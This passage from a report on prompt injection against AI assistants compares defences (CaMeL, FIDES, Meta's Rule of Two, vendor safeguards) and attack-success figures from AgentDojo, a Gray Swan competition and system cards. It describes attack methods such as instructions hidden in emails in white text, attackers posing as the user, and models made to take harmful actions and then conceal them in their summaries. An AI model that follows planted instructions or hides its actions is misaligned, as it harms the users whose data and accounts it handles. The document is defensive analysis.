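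Flexibility can also increase token use. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES and CaMeL. Researchers usually count a task as failed if a rule blocks it, but as completed if an unprotected assistant finishes it, even though a careful company would make that assistant ask for approval many times. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals, a basic system with labels needed up to 1.5 times fewer than one without labels, and completed as many tasks.

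A later agent built on top of FIDES takes the rules into account when it plans. It can ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten steps. The agent cut the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.9. However, the experiments assumed that the user always answers correctly, and approving a source is a bigger decision than approving one step. If a stranger had added an eleventh job to the email, perhaps in white text, a user who approved the email without noticing it would authorise that job too.

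### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule for designing assistants, not a piece of software. Until somebody can reliably detect injections, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

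If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the assistant. Meta's rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, whose third element was only outside communication, to include actions that change something. It therefore covers attacks on Gemini's household controls, such as opening Ana's window, as well as data theft.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that handles a person's email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require the user to check drafts to untrusted recipients before they are sent. For Ana's assistant, the last choice is probably the least disruptive, because an office assistant that can't read outsiders' mail or company files is of little use.

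The rule is far easier to apply than CaMeL or FIDES, and a manager can use it without understanding labels or interpreters. It is also cruder because it covers a whole session. One email from a stranger can force the assistant to seek approval even for harmless actions, while FIDES may still allow an action that the email didn't influence. Meta lets an assistant move from one permitted pair to another, for example by searching the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files. The developer has to make sure that a planted instruction doesn't remain active after the change and cause data to leave by another route.

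Meta acknowledges that an assistant can follow the Rule of Two and still give false answers, and that users may approve warnings blindly. CaMeL, FIDES and the Rule of Two all make an assistant safer by limiting what it can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, which recommends patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

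### What Microsoft, Google and OpenAI deploy

All three companies combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. According to disclosures about Copilot, Microsoft's safeguards include an injection classifier, filters on links and images, a browser allowlist, a sandbox for code and the employee's own permissions. Customers can add sensitivity labels. Microsoft has also described fixed blocks on known ways of sending data out. Its researchers developed FIDES, but that doesn't mean Copilot uses it.

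Google uses a similar mix of safeguards for Gemini. It has an injection classifier, checks web addresses before opening them, restricts outside images and links, and asks users to approve some risky operations. CaMeL also began as a research system at Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show that Gemini for Workspace has CaMeL's guarantees.

OpenAI says it trains its models to resist attacks and also uses sandboxes, protection against data theft through URLs, monitoring, access controls and audit logs. Lockdown Mode is optional, so most users still have browsing and connectors turned on and depend on these other safeguards.

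In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI advises companies to assume anything an agent reads may be hostile. It calls instructions alone a weak defence and recommends placing controls close to what they protect. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending limit, whatever the agent requests. A model that reviews actions can give useful warnings, but OpenAI says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

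The guide also leaves much of the work to customers. A vendor can secure its own servers, but each company has to decide which data an agent may reach, which actions need approval and who can stop the agent. A large company may have a security team for this, but a furniture company with one person looking after its computers will probably keep the vendor's default settings, so those defaults may matter more to Ana than any optional protection.

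### Safeguards by stage of attack

| Safeguard | Stage it addresses | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Outside text enters the context | Text that resembles known attacks | Ordinary office wording; disguised text; false alarms |
| Instruction hierarchy and training on attacks | The model treats the planted request as part of its task | Familiar attacks and open conflicts with the user's request | New wording; instructions that seem to fit the task |
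| Spotlighting | The model treats the planted request as part of its task | Some instructions in marked text | The model may obey anyway; probably weaker in some languages |
| Least privilege | The assistant reads data or uses a tool | Access that the task doesn't need | Data and tools that the task does need |
| Sensitivity labels | The assistant reads private data | Use of labelled files and emails | Missing labels; faults in enforcement |
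| User confirmation | The assistant is about to act | Actions that the user notices and refuses | Approval fatigue; misleading questions; actions that need no approval |
| Output checks | The answer carries data out | Links and images to unapproved sites | Approved services that pass data on |
| Lockdown Mode | Data leaves ChatGPT | Theft through live browsing, images and other disabled features | False answers; exceptions for permitted apps |
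| CaMeL | Planning, and each action | New steps; data sent to people who may not read it | False content; permitted but wrong actions; requests to obey a document |
| FIDES | Each action | Important actions influenced by untrusted text; data sent to people who may not read it | False content; small leaks through the choice of actions; badly chosen rules |
| Rule of Two | The design of the whole session | Attacks that need outside text, private access and an action together | False answers; careless approval |

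## How often do injections still succeed, and can the problem be fixed?

Companies that make language models now publish how often planted instructions succeed against their models. For Anthropic's models alone, the figures published in 2026 run from zero to nearly 79%. These figures come from different models and from tests that differ in who writes the attacks, how many tries the attackers get and what counts as success.

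### How AgentDojo tests an assistant

Many researchers use AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which others have tested CaMeL and FIDES. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of unread emails forwarded to a team leader, and an attacker who wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. A test of that pair would go roughly as follows:

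1. Software fills the simulated accounts and puts the attacker's instruction where an outsider could have written it, such as inside an email.
2. The assistant receives the user's request and works with its tools until it has finished.
3. A program inspects the accounts. It checks whether the team leader received the summary and, separately, whether the calendar went to the outside server.

An ordinary program checks what happened, which avoids the mistakes a language model makes when it grades answers. AgentDojo also gives the assistant the attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it. If the assistant fails then, its resistance to the planted version proves little, because it may be unable to do what the attacker wants.

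A test like this measures the attack success rate, which is the share of planted instructions the assistant carries out, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks it completes. Testers need both scores because an assistant that does nothing resists every attack.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the two scores work together. Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, ran 11 models on its own version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each. It then repeated the test with a short warning in the developer's instructions, telling the model to ignore commands in anything its tools return. These are the results for five of the models:

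| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with the warning | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |

The two task columns are for models without the warning. Attacks succeeded less often against Nemotron 3 Ultra than against Beam, but Nemotron also completed far fewer tasks, and Reflection AI attributes part of its low attack rate to not acting at all. Inkling's figures show that planted text can distract the assistant from what the user wanted even when the attack fails.

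### Why a fixed attack flatters a defence

The warning cut Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection AI used a single template for every attack, a message in which the attacker poses as the user and asks the assistant to do something else first, and did not change it after the warning was added. The result therefore doesn't show that a paragraph of text could nearly solve prompt injection.

A real attacker could change the attack. The warning allows tool results to supply values that the task needs, such as a file's location. An attacker who knew this might plant a false value instead of giving commands, much as a false email address in the meeting notes could mislead CaMeL's reader. Reflection AI's test can't show whether that would work, and the company states that it measured resistance to one fixed attack, not to people who adapt.

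Kimi K3's score of zero in 949 attempts does not quite rule out a true success rate of 0.3%, even against the same attack. At that rate, 949 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time.

Tests that don't change also get easier over time, because developers can train models on the same attacks or similar ones. In 2024, *AgentDojo* described its attacks as relatively simple and expected researchers to add better ones. OpenAI has since dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

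In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. If the tokens that Google inserted into emails worked mainly by breaking up trigger phrases, a test that kept reusing those phrases would make the tokens seem more effective than they are.

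*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025). Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted in response to a defence, easily got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. The 0% figures may well have been accurate for attackers who didn't adjust to the defence.

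A defence that an adaptive attacker can beat may still be useful, because it stops people who copy old attacks and slows down other attackers. To measure that benefit, testers have to report how much effort the attackers made.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues held a three-week public competition on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models, most of them from 2025, in 41 scenarios.

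In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls part of a marketing email in the same inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To win, the contestant usually had to get the assistant to take the harmful action and then give an answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

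Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at that low rate, at least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or about a third. At least one succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because a successful attack also had to be concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answers met the other conditions in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5's answers met them in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. If Ana's assistant sent the price file to a stranger and then mentioned this in its answer, the competition would count the attack as failed, even though the stranger would have the company's prices.

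In other ways, the rules favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation so far, knew exactly which action to cause, and could see the model's reply before trying again. A stranger emailing Ana has none of this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as the most an attacker could achieve in a single exchange. That claim seems too strong, because attackers with more skill, time or software might do better than the contestants.

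Contestants succeeded at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, so they had not run out of ideas when it ended. Some ideas also worked almost anywhere. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Products built on weaker models are therefore at risk from attacks developed against stronger ones.

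### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report

Gray Swan's competitions have also supplied a benchmark of stored attacks, which companies run on new models, reporting the results in their system cards. According to Anthropic's July 2026 figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models in that comparison, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

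Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a browser, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but the test was small enough that a model failing in 2% of such scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% against Astra within 15 attempts on 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled. If Sol ran without them, some of the improvement comes from the safeguards rather than the model.

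In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. Astra had therefore been trained against this kind of attack, and an attacker with a different approach might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

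Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the clearest comparison of results with and without added safeguards. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. Without the added safeguards, the newer Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of attacks and the older Sonnet 4 followed 13.8%. New safeguards around the models cut these rates to 1.4% and 2.0%. In this test, adding the safeguards reduced the rates more than switching to the newer model did.

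Much less data is available for Gemini. According to VentureBeat, Google had published no injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models by June 2026. The best outside figure comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who found that 16% of the competition's successful attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Safeguards around the model | Attacker's success |
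|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate per attempt | None described | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rate per attempt | None described | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's figures | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 | Not given by Schneier on Security | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 | Not given by Schneier on Security | 20.0% |
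| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | Rate per attempt | Unclear | 0.21% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate per attempt, 100 allowed | On | 1.4% |

### Which figures can be compared

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have a score of 8.5%, but Astra is much harder to attack than the matching numbers suggest. Gemini's score is the share of single attempts that worked, and most attempts came from people who were still experimenting. Astra's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, using attacks that Gray Swan had selected.

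The measured success rate of injections against GPT-5.6 Sol varies widely with the test. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success in Anthropic's figures and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark. They may have used different sets of attacks, versions of Sol or settings. In OpenAI's internal test, single attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI also built a simulated message board full of improper instructions and repeatedly revised it to get models to follow them. Sol did so in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

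For the same reason, the table doesn't establish that Astra is exactly four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Anthropic published its figures before Astra came out, and the disagreement over Sol suggests that the two companies' tests were not equally hard. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better, because the gap between it and Astra is larger than the disagreement over Sol, but this is an inference from two different tests.

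Success rates also depend on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In Reflection AI's tests, one fixed attack against Meta's Muse Glimmer succeeded 3% of the time in one set of simulated tasks and 17% in another.

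The safest comparisons are between models that one tester ran on the same attacks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 meets that standard. Reflection AI's results can be compared less safely with ordinary AgentDojo scores, because Reflection AI changed the software that runs the agent and shortened what the tools return. None of these tests measures how often injections succeed against Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini for Workspace as a whole, where a planted email also has to be retrieved and get past a classifier and checks on the answer.

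### What repetition does to a small percentage

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

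| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% | About 350 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | About 6,900 |

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. For Opus 5, a 0.2% chance per attempt would become 3.0% after 15 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 2.0%.

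The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of a model's tasks and succeed in 2% of attempts on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeated attempts don't help on the resistant half.

Learning has the opposite effect, because the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, while a person or program that studies each failure should improve. Benchmarks that replay stored attacks don't measure this improvement, so their results after 15 attempts may understate what a determined attacker could do in the same number.

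The stranger who wants the furniture company's discount could make 100 attempts by emailing Ana 100 times or by sending one email to each of 100 employees who can open the price file, and only one has to succeed. However, few real attackers can see why an email failed, and every failure may leave a record. In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. If the company notices the fifth attempt and blocks the sender, it won't receive the other 95 emails.

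### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

In that December 2025 post, David C argues that engineers who know SQL injection may be misled by its resemblance to prompt injection. In his example, a recruitment tool uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

If the tool only stored CVs in a database, the programmer could rule out the equivalent attack by sending the command and the CV separately, which is called a parameterised query. This works whatever the applicant writes.

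A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It processes the recruiter's request and the CV in the same way, by predicting the next token. Role tags, Spotlighting and training can make the model more likely to treat the CV as data, but David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Companies should expect some risk to remain, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system where that risk is unacceptable.

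He also fears a wave of prompt injection attacks like the earlier wave of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many developers had added databases to their websites without protecting them. It took about a decade of breaches before safer methods became the default. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the same month, admitting that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The best argument for this view is that any assistant that is useful because it acts on other people's messages has to trust some of them, and an attacker can imitate those. As with the email about the approved travel refund, the wording alone may not settle whether to act on a message, and even a careful human assistant would sometimes get this wrong.

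The argument from tokens shows only that the model's design doesn't enforce a boundary. Attacks could still become less common, because a model can learn a distinction that nobody built into it. Ye and colleagues found that models do represent who is speaking, though they often get it wrong, and OpenAI's internal failure rate fell about 18-fold from Sol to Astra. Programmers can also change how the surrounding program uses the model, much as they did for databases with the parameterised query, which didn't make databases any better at recognising hostile text.

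A new kind of model could prove David C wrong if it kept instructions and data separate internally and adaptive attackers could not get past that separation. If skilled attackers continue to succeed against each new model, as they did against all 13 in the competition, the evidence for his view will grow.

### Limiting the damage without a perfect model

CaMeL and FIDES are built on the assumption that some injections will fool the model, and they use rules outside it to limit the damage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as preventing indirect injection deterministically.

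Attackers can keep trying, which is a good reason to use rules enforced by software. If a model resists 99% of attempts, at least one of 100 independent attempts will probably succeed. A rule that blocks the price file from going to any address outside the company stops the thousandth email for the same reason it stopped the first. To get past it, the attacker has to find a mistake in the rule or in the software that applies it, and developers know how to correct such mistakes.

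David C's view is fairly close to this position, despite the dispute over whether injection can be fixed. He recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, and cites work by CaMeL's designers as one of the first major publications on the subject. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an assistant's decisions, because the same attacks worked on so many models.

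PYMNTS's description overstates the protection, however, because an injection can still make an assistant protected by FIDES give a false summary. Isolation also makes assistants somewhat less useful, as CaMeL's failure to complete some tasks showed. A critic could fairly object that companies will loosen rules that get in the way, removing the guarantee while people still rely on it.

A trial in a working office could test that reply. Ordinary administrators would write the rules, and hired attackers would spend several months trying to bypass them. The researchers would count completed tasks, requests for approval, and requests that staff approved but should have refused. The case for isolation would be strong if staff could do nearly as much as with an ordinary assistant and the attackers achieved nothing worse than false text. If staff kept asking for exceptions, the security results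 in simulated tests would be a poor guide to how well isolation works in real offices.

### Could better models make attacks rare enough?

Anthropic is the most hopeful about the models themselves. In late 2025 it still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", but said it was aiming for agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from it. Such agents would be enough for most users even without a guarantee of complete protection, just as people rely on spam filters that sometimes fail.

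The recent figures support this hope. Opus 5 cut the success rate within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%, and Anthropic reports that its largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to injection. Astra cut OpenAI's equivalent figure from 27.0% to 8.5%. A better model also helps where isolation can't, because it can read Ana's urgent emails before deciding what to do and may detect that a sentence in white text doesn't belong in her summary.

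Scale is the main difficulty. Suppose, as before, that ten injections a day reach Ana's company, and that each has a 0.2% chance of success. The company could then expect about seven successes from 3,650 attempts a year. That estimate is probably too high for a furniture company, because the 0.2% comes from attacks that had already worked against at least one model, while most real injections are crude. Other safeguards may also stop an attack after the model has followed the injected instructions. But even a much lower success rate could produce many successful attacks across a vendor's millions of customers.

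It is also unclear how well the improvements will hold against new attacks. Gray Swan gives each AI company the competition attacks that worked on its own models, to support research on resistance. A later model may then score well partly because it has trained on similar attacks. The same concern applies to OpenAI, which uses GPT-Red for both training and testing.

Companies also can't count on more capable models to solve the problem. Across the 13 models in the competition, those that did better on a hard science test were only slightly more resistant (a correlation of −0.31), and with so few models that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Resistance seems to depend more on how a company trains its model than on how capable the model is.

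Tests with new attacks would be the best way to find out whether the hope is justified. Dziemian and colleagues plan further quarterly competitions with new scenarios and current models. The case for better models would be much stronger if paid attackers needed more time and more attempts each year to beat them, including with attacks written after a model's release. Companies could help by publishing results for 1, 100 and 1,000 attempts on a shared set of attacks, with safeguards both on and off. Customers would also need to know how often attacks succeed against the finished products, and only vendors have the records to measure this.
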